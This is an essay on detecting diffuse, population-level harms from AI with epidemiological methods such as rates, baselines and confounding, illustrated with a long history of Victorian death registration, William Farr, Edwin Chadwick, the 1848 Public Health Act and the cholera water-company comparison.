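# Detecting diffuse, population-level harms from AI before they become entrenched

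## Why diffuse harms show up only as rates

A diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people that no single case can prove it, but a comparison of rates can. Air pollution, for example, shortens lives across a city, yet no doctor can tell which cardiac patients would have stayed well in cleaner air. Some researchers suspect that artificial intelligence (AI) causes harms of this kind, because chatbots, recommendation systems and automated decisions reach very large numbers of people and may change each person's chances of harm only slightly. The methods for finding such harms come from epidemiology, the study of how illness and its causes vary across populations. One of the best documented early national uses of these methods is the registration of deaths in Victorian England.

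An acute incident, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, happens at a known time and place, and investigators can trace the steps from the software to the injury. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response to ten AI incidents. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with an identifiable cause, but badly for what the paper calls standing conditions, which are low-level harms that go on continuously across a large population with no clear beginning or end. A usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the AI, and that can't be determined for a single conversation between a depressed person and a chatbot. The criteria caught psychological harm only after the assessors had grouped many conversations into one cluster.

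Gomez and colleagues say the same of the sexualised fake images that users made in bulk with the AI system Grok. This is less convincing, because each of those images is plainly the tool's product and only the scale is hard to grasp. With a diffuse harm, the individual case does not show that the technology was involved. The paper's practical suggestion is more convincing. An alarm triggered by the mere presence of a standing condition would never stop, so the useful trigger is an abnormal change in the condition's rate, severity or distribution.

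### Counts, rates and baselines

A rate is the number of harmful events divided by the number of people, uses or hours in which the harm could have occurred. When people come and go, epidemiologists often use person-time, which adds up how long each person was at risk. Someone who signed up for a product at the start of November contributes two months to that year's total.

The numerator and denominator of a rate each need a written rule. The numerator's rule is the case definition, which says what counts as one instance of the harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) has analysts fill in a template before they count anything. They specify who is at risk, what creates the opportunity for harm, which event counts, and over what period. Without such a template, two people counting "chatbot harms" will probably count different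 things.

A change in a rate's denominator can affect the rate more than a change in the number of events. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 16,782 deaths among non-Hispanic Americans of more than one race in 2024, and 17,082 in 2025. Although deaths rose slightly, the group's age-adjusted death rate fell from 333.9 to 187.3 per 100,000. A real fall of that size in one year is hardly believable. The method for estimating the population changed between the two years, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that such changes can distort rates, particularly for small groups.

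A rate is evidence of harm only when compared with a baseline, the rate expected without exposure to the suspected cause. The baseline may come from the same population at an earlier date or from a similar population that the cause has not reached. Either can mislead because of confounding, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Glossary* defines as the distortion of a link between exposure and outcome by a third variable related to both. Age is the most common confounder. A seaside town full of pensioners has a high crude death rate (deaths divided by population, with no adjustment for the population's make-up) even if its air is healthy. Standardisation recalculates the rates of two populations as if their make-up were the same.

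### What a rise in reports can mean

Someone has to collect data on the events, which in public health is called surveillance. CDC's *Introduction to Public Health Surveillance* describes it as the ongoing, systematic collection and analysis of health data, closely tied to action. Health agencies also use surveillance to find individual patients and their contacts, but detecting diffuse harms depends on tracking rates across a whole population. In passive reporting, an agency waits for doctors, firms or the public to send reports, which is cheap but gives incomplete results. In active surveillance, the agency looks for cases itself, for instance by calling every clinic in a district each Friday or by searching surveys and registers for unreported cases.

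Most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from databases that editors compile from news stories, a secondhand form of passive reporting. Mengesha and colleagues note that such databases lean towards dramatic events and miss chronic and diffuse harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, explains that slow harms such as dependency or subtle persuasion "rarely produce a discrete reportable event".

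Even for harms that people do report, a raw count mixes three quantities. Mengesha and colleagues make this point, as do Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. Written as an identity:

reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms reported

In an invented example, a product has one million users and harms one in 10,000 of them each year, and one in ten harms is reported. That gives 100 harms and 10 reports in the first year. In the second year, there are 20 reports. Any of the following would produce that increase.

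| What changed | Users | Harms per 10,000 users | Share reported | Actual harms | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1 million | 1 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| More people use it | 2 million | 1 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| It became more dangerous | 1 million | 2 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| People report more | 1 million | 1 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Use and reporting doubled, danger halved | 2 million | 0.5 | 20% | 100 | 20 |

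In the last row, the product has become safer, but reports have doubled. To estimate the product's danger from reports, an analyst has to divide by both the exposure and the share of harms reported. If that share stays constant, it cancels out when comparing two years, but a wave of press coverage is likely to change it. Mengesha and colleagues observe that, for most types of AI harm, the data on deployment and use needed to estimate exposure either do not exist or are not public.

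When a harm is diffuse, the third factor, the share reported, can be close to zero. People report a harm only when they suspect a cause, and someone whose risk has risen by a few per cent has no particular reason to suspect one. When the share reported is close to zero, so is the product of the three factors, whatever the true harm.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, 10,000 a year suffer some serious outcome, or 10 per 100,000. A new product gains 20 million users and raises their risk by 15 per cent. Without the product, the users would have suffered 2,000 of these outcomes a year; now they suffer 2,300. The other 80 million people still suffer 8,000, so the national total rises from 10,000 to 10,300, or 3 per cent.

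If chance were the only source of variation, 300 extra cases in a year might be noticed, because a yearly count that averages 10,000 would usually stay within about 200 of that average. But real counts also vary for many other reasons. *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025) lists 47,511 suicides in 2019, 45,979 in 2020, 48,183 in 2021 and 49,476 in 2022. Those changes of about −3, +5 and +3 per cent are several times what chance alone would produce, yet the age-adjusted rate had no statistically significant trend between 2018 and 2023. An extra 3 per cent could go unnoticed among changes of that size. It would stand out more when counts are steadier, as they were later, with 48,824 suicides in 2024 and a provisional 48,789 in 2025 according to Ahmad and colleagues, but a jump in the national total would still not show what caused it. A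 product also rarely gains 20 million users overnight, so the 300 extra cases would probably build up over several years.

The harm that was nearly invisible in the total becomes clear when users are compared with everyone else. The rate is 11.5 per 100,000 among users and 10 per 100,000 among the rest of the population. With numbers this large, chance is unlikely to explain the 15 per cent excess, which has a statistical uncertainty range of roughly 10 to 20 per cent. But the comparison is possible only if somebody knows which of the 10,300 people affected used the product. Reports from the public would not give the same result. If every affected user blamed the product and reported it, there would be 2,300 reports, and 2,000 of those people would have suffered the outcome anyway.

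The comparison still does not prove that the product caused the difference. Suppose the product is harmless but appeals more to people prone to depression. If their risk is 37 per 100,000 and everyone else's is 7, and they make up 15 per cent of users but 10 per cent of non-users, the rates are 11.5 per 100,000 for users and 10 for non-users, exactly the figures above. In that case the national total would already have been 10,300 before the product arrived, but the national series cannot establish whether the total changed by 3 per cent between years. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, identify this problem in their design for a study of chatbots and teenage depression, since teenagers prone to depression may seek out the chatbots.

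The remedy is to compare depression-prone users with depression-prone non-users and see whether the gap remains. In the harmless version it disappears, because the figure is 37 in both groups. But this works only for traits that somebody has recorded. Confounding can also hide a real harm. Employed people die at lower rates than the general population because severe illness keeps people out of work, which epidemiologists call the healthy worker effect. AI use may have a similar bias. In a survey of 1,163 US adults that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 73 per cent of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, against 41 per cent of those with at least a bachelor's degree. If users start out healthier than non-users, a product could raise their risk by 15 per cent and still leave the two groups with equal crude rates.

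Even a sound comparison does not identify who was harmed. If the product caused the 300 extra cases, they are about one in eight of the 2,300, and nothing in any one person's history may distinguish them from the rest.

### Exposure without use

AI often affects people who do not use it, contrary to the example's assumption. Parikh and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on air pollution, where ambient exposure is the concentration of a pollutant in the shared air and personal exposure is what one individual breathes. Personal exposure to AI is direct, chosen use, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient exposure comes from living among institutions and information that AI systems shape. Someone who has never opened ChatGPT may still have an insurer that uses AI to decide claims, read a news feed that an algorithm has ranked, or wait in an emergency department where software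 sets the order of patients.

Use and exposure also overlap. Recommendation systems learn from everyone's behaviour, so one person's use can alter what friends and neighbours see. Parikh and colleagues concede that the distinction is unclear in practice, because a person scrolling through health videos is making a choice and is also subject to the ranking. They add that AI exposure, unlike soot, may do good as well as harm, perhaps at different doses.

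Ambient exposure makes comparisons between users and non-users understate the harm. If the product in the invented country also raises non-users' risk by 5 per cent, to 10.5 per 100,000, there are now 700 extra cases a year. Comparing users at 11.5 with non-users at 10.5 would attribute 200 of them to the product and miss the other 500, because the non-users' rate has also risen. Company usage logs cannot correct this because they cover only active users. Parikh and colleagues liken relying on them to studying the effects of smoking with data from people who buy cigarettes. Measuring the effects of ambient exposure requires comparisons between places, or before and after a change in law or in the design of a system. These comparisons need records from places and years in which exposure was low.

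### Entrenchment

Such records become harder to find as a technology spreads. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, described the broader difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, when a technology is still easy to change, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify changing it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

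*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908, changing how people built and used cars would have been easy, but no one could have foreseen the smog or the lead in petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing them too. A technology is entrenched when so many people rely on it that its harms are hard to reverse, or that no unexposed group remains to reveal them.

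The second half of that definition goes beyond Collingridge, whose dilemma assumes that consequences eventually become apparent. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the three assumptions on which the dilemma rests, which concern knowledge, time and power. Diffuse harms give good reason to question the assumption about knowledge. When the invented product has one million users, the harm adds 15 cases to an expected 100, and chance can easily move a count of 100 by that much. At 20 million users, comparing users with non-users works well. At 99 million, the comparison is weak again, because the baseline now rests on one million holdouts, who are probably unusual in other ways. Once everyone uses the product, nobody is left to compare with. The national total is 15 per cent higher, but if adoption took ten years, it rose by about 1.4 per cent a year.

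Collingridge advised choosing corrigible technologies, whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply, and keeping other options open. Croy objects that the choice is seldom between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, because predictability is a matter of degree. The effects of an electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier to foresee than those of a petrol car in 1908. He also objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody in 1908 could have put a price on monitoring a kind of air pollution that nobody expected. The second objection is fair for monitoring designed around one predicted harm but weaker for general records, because people can register every death, with the age, place and cause, without guessing which technology will turn out to be dangerous.

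## Death registration in England and Wales and what it made possible, 1837 to 1875

England and Wales began to keep a general record of deaths on 1 July 1837, when civil registration came into force. Until then the main source was the registers of baptisms and burials kept by parish clergy, which missed many people outside the Church of England and were a poor guide to causes of death. Parliament mainly wanted better legal proof of descent and a register open to all denominations, but the new system also supplied death rates for every district in the country, and in 1848 Parliament wrote one such rate into law.

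### From a death to a death rate

In 1834 Parliament grouped parishes into poor law unions to administer relief to the destitute. In most places these unions became registration districts, each with several local registrars. After a death, someone who had been present, or the occupier of the house, told the registrar the dead person's name, sex, age and occupation, and the time, place and cause of death. Every quarter, copies of the entries went to the General Register Office (GRO) in London. The cause was the least reliable entry, because the registrar often had only the family's account. Doctors had no legal duty to certify causes until an Act of 1874, which also tightened the duty to register.

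The Registrar-General headed the office. T. H. Lister was the first to hold the post, followed by Major George Graham from 1842 to 1879. William Farr, a doctor and medical journalist born to poor farm labourers, produced the statistics. He became compiler of abstracts in 1839, which Eyler (2002), in *Constructing vital statistics*, describes as a minor clerical post that Farr made far more important than its creators could have imagined. Farr was already a reformer when he joined the office, and he spent forty years arguing that industrial cities caused unnecessary disease and cost the nation enormous sums in lost labour.

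Doctors and families used several names for the same disease, and vague words for many others, so Farr first had to draw up a standard list of causes and sort the entries into it. The results appeared in weekly returns, which covered London from 1840, and in quarterly returns, which gave provisional figures for selected districts (117 of them in early 1848). The annual reports were fuller but took longer. The Registrar-General's eleventh, which covered 1848, has a printing date of 1852.

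Local doctors depended on this service. The medical officer for Mile End Old Town, in east London, reported to its Vestry that the ratio of deaths to inhabitants was a fair sign of a district's sanitary state. It became more useful once the returns also gave the disease, age, sex, residence and occupation. When the local registrars in Hanover Square stopped supplying particulars one October in the 1860s, the medical officer there told the Vestry of the Parish of Saint George that he could still get total births and deaths from the weekly returns, but had lost one of his main sources on where in the parish each disease was common.

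The population figures needed to calculate death rates came from the census, held every ten years. The 1831 census had not asked people their ages, so the actuary Thomas Rowe Edmonds, whose work Farr admired, had to combine recent deaths with the ages recorded in 1821. Because the 1841 census asked for ages, Farr could compare the deaths at each age that year with the number of people living at that age, and build the first national life table from registered deaths.

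A life table follows an imaginary group of newborns through life at the death rates of one period. If *l* people are alive at age *x*, and *p* is the probability of surviving another year, then *l* × *p* are alive at age *x* + 1, and so on. Calculating *p* directly for every age would have taken a great deal of work and carried every misreported age into the table. Farr instead calculated mortality at selected ages and filled the gaps with a rule that the mathematician Benjamin Gompertz had published in 1825 and Edmonds had rediscovered. Under this rule, the death rate changes by a constant percentage per year of age within each long stage of life. Edmonds calculated that it falls by 32.4 per cent a year in infancy, rises by 2.99 per cent a year in adult life and rises by 7.97 per cent a year in old age. At those rates, the risk of dying doubles about every 24 years in adulthood and about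 every nine years in old age.

Registration also helped Farr answer the objection that saving lives would only produce more misery, which seemed to follow from the economist Thomas Malthus's argument that population always tends to outrun food. Eyler describes how Farr used the marriage and birth registers for 1839 to 1841 to do this. The average age at first marriage was 24 for women and 25 for men, more than a fifth of people never married, and only one in seven women of childbearing age had a child in a given year. Farr concluded that people were already limiting their numbers and did not need disease to do it.

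### Could anyone starve to death?

A list of causes decides which deaths a government can count, and Farr's list was in dispute almost at once. In the Registrar-General's first annual report, Farr attributed 63 of roughly 148,000 deaths in the second half of 1837 to starvation. He added that hunger killed many more people than the registers indicated, because it usually did so by way of disease. In 1839 Edwin Chadwick, the secretary of the Poor Law Commission, objected. (Chadwick seems to have helped Farr get his job.) The historian Christopher Hamlin reconstructs the quarrel in his 1995 article *Could You Starve to Death in England in 1839?*

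Chadwick had a great deal at stake because he had helped write the report behind the poor law of 1834, under which people who wanted relief were supposed to enter a workhouse. Bastos (2024) explains in *Eradicating the germs of pauperism* that the workhouse was deliberately unpleasant, so that only the desperate would apply. Defenders of the system argued that nobody had to starve, because the workhouse was always available. An official table of starvation deaths undermined that argument at a time when the law had many opponents.

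Chadwick examined the individual cases behind the figure. Some were infants who had died from lack of breast milk. In others he pointed to illness, exposure, drink or a failure to ask for relief. He argued that none of these cases showed that the poor law had let anyone starve. He also held that fever came mainly from filth and bad air, and that it attacked well-fed people who lived near them.

Farr replied that such a narrow test would hide most of the harm. Hungry people sell their clothes and go without fuel, and then an infection or a cold winter kills them. If the registrar writes down only the last illness, these deaths are counted under typhus or consumption, and the records don't show the effect of hunger.

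Chadwick was right that the category needed a case definition. A starved adult and a baby whose mother had no milk may call for different remedies, and 63 entries by different registrars were unlikely to follow one rule. But his case-by-case review could not test Farr's larger claim, even if it disproved all 63 cases. Farr was describing a diffuse harm, in which hunger raises the risk of dying from many diseases without necessarily being the sole cause of any single death. Testing this would have required comparing death rates in years when bread was expensive and years when it was cheap, or among well-paid and badly paid workers in similar streets.

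The choice of category also affected the choice of remedy, since a death from typhus could be used to argue for drains, while one from starvation raised the question of wages or relief. Chadwick readily used Farr's figures when they supported the case for drains. His 1842 report on the sanitary condition of labourers opened with 56,461 deaths in 1838 from epidemic, endemic and contagious diseases, most of which he considered preventable. A contemporary review, *General Report on the Sanatory Condition of the Labouring Population*, quotes his comparison of this loss to emptying the whole county of Westmorland of people every year.

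Hamlin argues that public health lost much of its concern with poverty, work and food when Chadwick's view prevailed. That seems right about policy, though the list of causes of death was not solely responsible. Farr's weekly tables kept a heading for deaths from violence, privation, cold and intemperance. In 1854 John Simon, medical officer to the City of London, argued that when wages would not buy enough food and decent lodging, ratepayers later paid the difference for the labourer's medical care and burial. The idea that poverty caused deaths survived, as did some of the figures, but the new health authorities had powers over sewers and water, not wages.

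### Twenty-three deaths per thousand

The Public Health Act 1848 created a General Board of Health in London, with Chadwick as a member, and allowed for local boards that could build sewers, clean streets and supply water. Under section 8, printed in the Irish Statute Book's *Public Health Act 1848*, the process could start in two ways. At least a tenth of a place's ratepayers could petition, with a minimum of 30 signatures. The General Board could also act without a petition if the Registrar-General's returns showed that deaths had averaged more than 23 a year per 1,000 inhabitants over at least seven years.

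The Board's powers at that point were limited. The Act allowed it to send an inspector to hold a public inquiry "if and when they shall think fit". The inspector heard witnesses on drains, water and burial grounds; in Bedford, people brought at least 40 complaints to the opening. If a place had not petitioned, section 10 of the Act, as given in the Irish Statute Book, allowed the Board to apply the Act there only by a provisional order, which had no force until Parliament confirmed it. If a place had petitioned, the Privy Council could usually apply the Act by order, provided that the place's boundaries stayed the same and it had no local improvement Act of its own.

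Historians disagree about whether the Board could impose local boards. Fee and Brown, in *The Public Health Act of 1848*, write that it could where mortality was above the line, whereas Bastos writes that it could not. By the text of the Act, the death rate could start a compulsory process, but Parliament had to complete it. Even then, a local board gained powers to build but no general duty to use them, so a town that did not want sewers could have a board forced on it and still not build any.

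The Board rarely used the mortality route. By the end of 1853 it had received petitions from 284 places and applied the Act in 182, with a total population of more than two million. The towns keenest to join were often small and fairly healthy, and the first fifteen to petition averaged fewer than 18,000 inhabitants. The low price may explain some of their interest. In a statement printed in The Gazette, the government's official journal, the Board put the average cost of coming under the Act at £112, little more than a twelfth of the cost of a private Act of Parliament with similar powers.

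Averaging over seven years had a statistical purpose as well as a political one. A town of 20,000 people with a death rate of exactly 23 per 1,000 has 460 deaths a year, and chance commonly moves its annual rate by about 1 per 1,000. Averaging over seven years reduces this variation to about 0.4. Epidemics move the rate much more than chance does. *Local politics and public health in mid-nineteenth-century Plymouth* gives the figures for a town where the Act set off one of the bitterest political arguments in its history. The last column below recalculates the rates as if the population had stayed at its 1841 level.

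| Year | Estimated population | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 | Deaths per 1,000 of the 1841 population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 38,110 | 829 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| 1842 | 39,693 | 1,107 | 27.9 | 29.0 |
| 1843 | 41,277 | 887 | 21.5 | 23.3 |
| 1844 | 42,860 | 1,022 | 23.8 | 26.8 |
| 1845 | 44,430 | 749 | 16.9 | 19.7 |

*Local politics and public health in mid-nineteenth-century Plymouth* includes a table of death rates for five years. Two of the rates are above the threshold of 23, but the average is 22.4. If the population is held at the last census figure, the average rises to 24.1, which is above the threshold. The table's population estimates grow by nearly the same number each year, which suggests linear interpolation between the censuses of 1841 and 1851. Nobody could have done that in 1848, before the second census. An official who assumed slower growth would have calculated a higher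 death rate from the same deaths.

Averaging also made the trigger slow. If a new hazard suddenly raised a town's rate from 20 to 26, the seven-year average would not pass 23 until the fourth year, and the town would then have to wait for the figures. That delay was tolerable for cesspools, which had been there for generations, but it would be a problem for a hazard that spread quickly.

Fee and Brown treat 23 per 1,000 as the national death rate, but the average for the 1840s was slightly lower, at about 22.4. A threshold near the national average identifies only places that are worse than usual, so the usual death rate passes as acceptable. If every English town had been equally filthy, a deadly town might not have stood out.

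The Act also left out London. Parliament dealt with the City of London, the capital's old centre, under a separate Act. The Spectator (1948) gives the City a population of 125,500 and a death rate of 30 per 1,000 in the late 1840s. Rates in its sub-districts ran from about 20 to about 40, so even an overall rate well above the threshold hid far worse places. In Whitechapel, just to the east, the Medical Officer of Health reported 27 deaths per 1,000 for 1855 and regarded the figure with "some little satisfaction" because it had been higher.

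### Two water companies

A high death rate could show that a district was unhealthy, but not why. The best-known attempt to find out why was a study of cholera in south London, which used death records from the registration system and evidence of exposure from two private companies.

The Lambeth Company and the Southwark and Vauxhall Company sold water in the same area, to similar people who often lived side by side. During the cholera epidemic of 1848–49, both took their water from parts of the Thames polluted with sewage. Before the next epidemic, in 1853–54, Lambeth moved its intake to a cleaner stretch upstream. The physician John Snow, who believed that cholera spread through water, saw the chance to compare their customers and traced the water supply behind the first 1,514 deaths of the 1854 outbreak. Farr briefly continued the inquiry from the GRO. The General Board of Health then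 extended it to both epidemics, using the companies' lists of the houses they supplied.

| Company | Cholera deaths per 10,000 people supplied, 1848–49 | 1853–54 |
|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall (foul water both times) | 118 | 130 |
| Lambeth (foul, then cleaner) | 125 | 37 |

Lambeth's rate fell by 70 per cent while its competitor's rose by 10 per cent. The two companies' customers were neighbours, so bad air or poverty could not easily explain why one group improved so much, and Lambeth's customers had not been safer in the first epidemic. This makes the comparison much stronger than one between a clean town and a dirty one.

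It also needed more than a death register. The Board's officers had to match each death to a house and each house to a water company, which took many months, and the results were ready only in the spring of 1856. The companies' records correspond to the list of users in the previous section's invented example. Without them, investigators would still have seen a terrible epidemic in south London, but would have had almost no way to separate the effect of the water from that of the area's other harmful conditions.

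### Whether counting the dead led to reform

Considerable evidence supports the claim that measurement made mortality a matter for government. Simon Szreter, in *The G.R.O. and the Public Health Movement in Britain, 1837–1914* (2005), describes a deliberate publicity campaign. The GRO used its weekly and quarterly bulletins to compare places and make local people aware of preventable death, while its annual and ten-yearly reports gave scientists a more rigorous analysis. The office chose to publish the local bulletins, which no statute required. The government's chief medical officer later used the figures to investigate negligent local authorities.

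In one quarterly return, for example, the office counted 55,755 deaths in the towns in 92 days and calculated that there would have been only about 38,000 at the death rate of the other districts. It described the remaining 17,000 or more as people who had perished untimely. None of them could be named, and the calculation did not account for differences in age and occupation, which critics would soon raise. But expressing the gap between the two rates as a number of deaths gave the campaign a figure that newspapers could print.

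Szreter argues that official death rates influenced towns by removing a reason to delay sanitary works, which is a more modest claim than that the numbers shocked them into action. Ratepayers thought these works were extremely expensive, and uncertainty about the basic facts had helped them justify waiting. This argument fits Plymouth, where supporters of reform had a stronger case but still faced opposition. It fits less well with the small, healthy towns that petitioned first, since they had the least to be ashamed of.

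Official sanitary inquiry began in the poor law administration before the Registrar-General had published an annual report, so the annual reports cannot have prompted it. In 1838 the doctors Neil Arnott, James Kay and Thomas Southwood Smith reported to the Poor Law Commission on fever among London's poor, and recommended sewers, water and street cleaning. Their reports prompted Chadwick's 1842 inquiry, *Report to Her Majesty's Principal Secretary of State for the Home Department*. The Commission had its own interest in the subject because a main purpose of the 1834 law was to reduce the cost of relief. A labourer who died of fever could leave a family dependent on the rates, and ratepayers could see that cost without national mortality figures.

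Chadwick's report did not persuade mainly by statistics either. It began with the registration figures for 1838, but much of the rest was accounts from his local correspondents, which the contemporary reviewer called "alleged facts". According to Bastos, the report sold more than 100,000 copies. Readers probably remembered the descriptions of courts and cesspools better than the tables. The royal commission that followed in 1843 gathered more of the same mixed evidence, so it is hard to credit the registers alone with the Act of 1848.

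Cholera arrived in 1831 and caused panic out of proportion to its share of deaths. Bastos notes that its toll was comparable to those of smallpox, typhus or tuberculosis, which people had grown used to. The government revived a central health board that year, and some 1,200 local boards formed, but the central board was gone by the end of 1832 and the emergency powers lapsed. Cholera was approaching again when Parliament passed the 1848 Act. Over the following fifteen months, the disease killed more than 54,000 people in England.

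Cholera does not fully explain the Act either. The Health Foundation, a British charity, traces the Act's provisions to the findings and recommendations of Chadwick's report. The government had already introduced comprehensive health bills in 1845 and 1847, and the second failed partly because members disliked central control and partly because it alarmed commercial interests. Comparing the two epidemics cannot isolate the effect of the registers, because there were only two and their circumstances differed in many ways. The health boards of 1832, which predated registration, disappeared with the disease, whereas the board Parliament set up in 1848 was meant to last at least five years. But by 1848 Britain also had the poor law unions, Chadwick's report and a royal commission's recommendations. Most plausibly, cholera made reform urgent, while the slower evidence on ordinary mortality helped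 to make the case for permanent institutions.

Measurement did not protect those institutions. Opponents accused the General Board of dictating to towns, and engineers resented that its inspectors could do private work for the towns they inspected. The power to act on a death rate increased the hostility, since it gave the Board a reputation for coercion without the means to make an unwilling town build anything. Chadwick lost office in 1854. In 1858 Parliament abolished the Board, and the legislation that replaced it dropped the power to create a local board on the grounds of high mortality. The Health Foundation's *Public Health Act 1858* records that responsibility for local boards went to the Home Office and the remaining duties to the Privy Council, where Simon became chief medical officer. The GRO continued to count deaths after the death rate had lost its legal force, and Simon's use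 of its figures in his investigations may have achieved more than the legal trigger did.

Knowing that too many people were dying also did not ensure the right remedy. Chadwick sensibly wanted running water to carry refuse away from houses, but London's sewers carried it into the Thames, from which many people drank. Bastos writes that this worsened the spread of cholera. The comparison between water companies could reveal the mistake, but the district death rates used to justify the sewers could not.

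Death rates themselves took decades to fall. The Registrar-General's averages for England and Wales, with no adjustment for age, were as follows.

| Period | Deaths per 1,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| 1841–50 | 22.4 |
| 1851–60 | 22.2 |
| 1861–70 | 22.5 |
| 1871–80 | 21.4 |
| 1881–90 | 19.1 |
| 1891–1900 | 18.2 |

The national death rate hardly moved for thirty years after the first annual reports. One reason is that action was slow even in towns that had accepted the Act. Of the 182 places under it at the end of 1853, The Gazette lists only 13 with their main works complete. Another is that people kept moving into towns, where death rates were higher, so the national rate could stay level while conditions improved in both town and country. The series might have looked better without the growth of the towns, but it does not support the idea that publishing death rates brought them down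 quickly.

The larger gains came later. After allowing for the ageing of the population, *Mortality in England and Wales from 1848 to 1947* puts the male death rate in 1947 at 42 per cent of its level in 1846–50. The gains came last to infants in industrial towns. *Infant mortality and social causality*, by Nosrati, Kelly and Szreter, examines why these infants' death rates were still high and still varied widely between towns at the start of the twentieth century, more than sixty years after registration began.

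## The dispute over average age at death and crude death rates

In the 1840s, statisticians learned to separate the effect of age on a district's death rate from the effect of the place itself. They did so while arguing about average age at death, a measure even more misleading than the crude death rate. Chadwick had devoted a chapter of his 1842 report to average age at death.

### Seventeen in Manchester, fifty-two in Rutland

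Chadwick calculated the mean age at death for each class in a given place. *Updating Edwin Chadwick's seminal work on geographical inequalities by occupation* (Green, Dorling and Mitchell, 2018) reprints his results for five places.

| Place | Gentry and professionals | Tradesmen | Labourers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutland | 52 | 41 | 38 |
| Leeds | 44 | 27 | 19 |
| Liverpool | 35 | 22 | 15 |
| Manchester | 38 | 20 | 17 |
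| Bolton | 34 | 23 | 18 |

Labourers in Manchester did not typically die at 17. The average was so low because a large share of the dead were small children.

*Edwin Chadwick and the Poverty of Statistics* (Hanley, 2002) traces these figures to Chadwick's dispute with William Pulteney Alison, a professor of medicine in Edinburgh who held that destitution was the main reason fever spread. Chadwick blamed filth and bad air, as he had in his quarrel with Farr. He pointed out that farm labourers in Rutland were among the worst-paid workers in the country, and that Manchester factory workers earned at least twice as much. Yet the average age at death was 38 for Rutland's labourers and 17 for Manchester's. Manchester's gentry, far richer than either group, also averaged 38. Chadwick reasoned that if poverty were the main cause of early death, Rutland's labourers should have had the lowest average.

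He also wanted to show that cities did not have to be deadly. Comparing Manchester with the countryside could not do this, because most people already believed that towns were unhealthy by nature. But the middle classes of Bath had nearly the same average age at death as farmers in rural Wiltshire, which suggested that people could live in a town without dying early.

These comparisons were well designed, because looking at one class across several places, and several classes within one place, let Chadwick vary one suspected cause while holding the other roughly steady. But a death rate for labourers requires a count of living labourers, and nobody had one. In August 1840 he asked the GRO for the average length of life in each class, which it could not provide because it did not sort deaths by class. He then turned to local doctors, clergy and poor law clerks, who went through the registers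 and assigned each death to one of his three classes. They eventually supplied most of the data for more than 25,000 deaths. Average age at death suited this material because it can be calculated without a count of the living.

Hanley argues that Chadwick's measure was no worse than those of his contemporaries. In 1840 and 1841 Farr assumed that if one person in 50 died each year, the average length of life was 50 years. That holds only in a stationary population, whose size and mix of ages do not change, and England's population was growing quickly. Chadwick also liked his measure because infant deaths lowered it sharply. He thought infants were the most sensitive to bad surroundings, and about 15 per cent of them died nationally. This is a fair defence of his decision to collect the figures, but it does not justify his conclusions, because the average also falls when a town has more infants,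 even if the town is no more dangerous to them.

### Equal risks, different averages

Chadwick defended his measure before the Statistical Society of London on 18 December 1843. The actuary F. G. P. Neison replied at the next meeting, on 15 January 1844. He objected that no two districts had the same mix of ages, so the average age at death could differ between them even if their inhabitants faced the same risks.

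Two invented towns, each with 10,000 people, show how this happens. The annual risk of dying at each age is the same in both, but one is a mill town that has attracted young families and the other is a cathedral town with more old people.

| Age | Deaths per 1,000 a year | Average age of those who die | Mill town: people | Mill town: deaths | Cathedral town: people | Cathedral town: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
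| Under 5 | 70 | 1 | 1,500 | 105 | 1,000 | 70 |
| 5 to 64 | 10 | 35 | 8,300 | 83 | 8,200 | 82 |
| 65 and over | 90 | 75 | 200 | 18 | 800 | 72 |
| All ages | | | 10,000 | 206 | 10,000 | 224 |

The average age at death is 21 in the mill town and 37 in the cathedral town, so Chadwick would have judged the mill town much worse. The crude death rate is 20.6 per 1,000 in the mill town and 22.4 in the cathedral town, which makes the cathedral town look slightly worse. Both conclusions are wrong, because moving from one town to the other would not change anyone's risk of dying.

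Real districts differed by as much as these. Henry Rumsey's *Essays and Papers on Some Fallacies of Statistics* (1875) gives figures from the debate for London districts. Children under five made up 14.5 per cent of the population in poor Bethnal Green and 8.6 per cent in rich St George's, Hanover Square. The average age at death was nearly 26 in Bethnal Green and 28 in the Bloomsbury parishes, but with Bethnal Green's mix of ages, Bloomsbury's average would have been 24½. Bloomsbury was therefore less healthy than Bethnal Green, even though its average age at death was higher. London's average was about 29. With London's mix of ages, Hereford's average would have fallen from 38 to 31 and Sheffield's would have risen from 23 to 28.

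Farr found the same error in Chadwick's evidence for drains. In Leicester, the average age at death was 13½ in the undrained streets and 23½ in the drained ones. But some of the undrained streets were new and full of young immigrants, while the drained streets housed the town's older families. Drains may have saved lives, but nobody could tell how many from those two averages.

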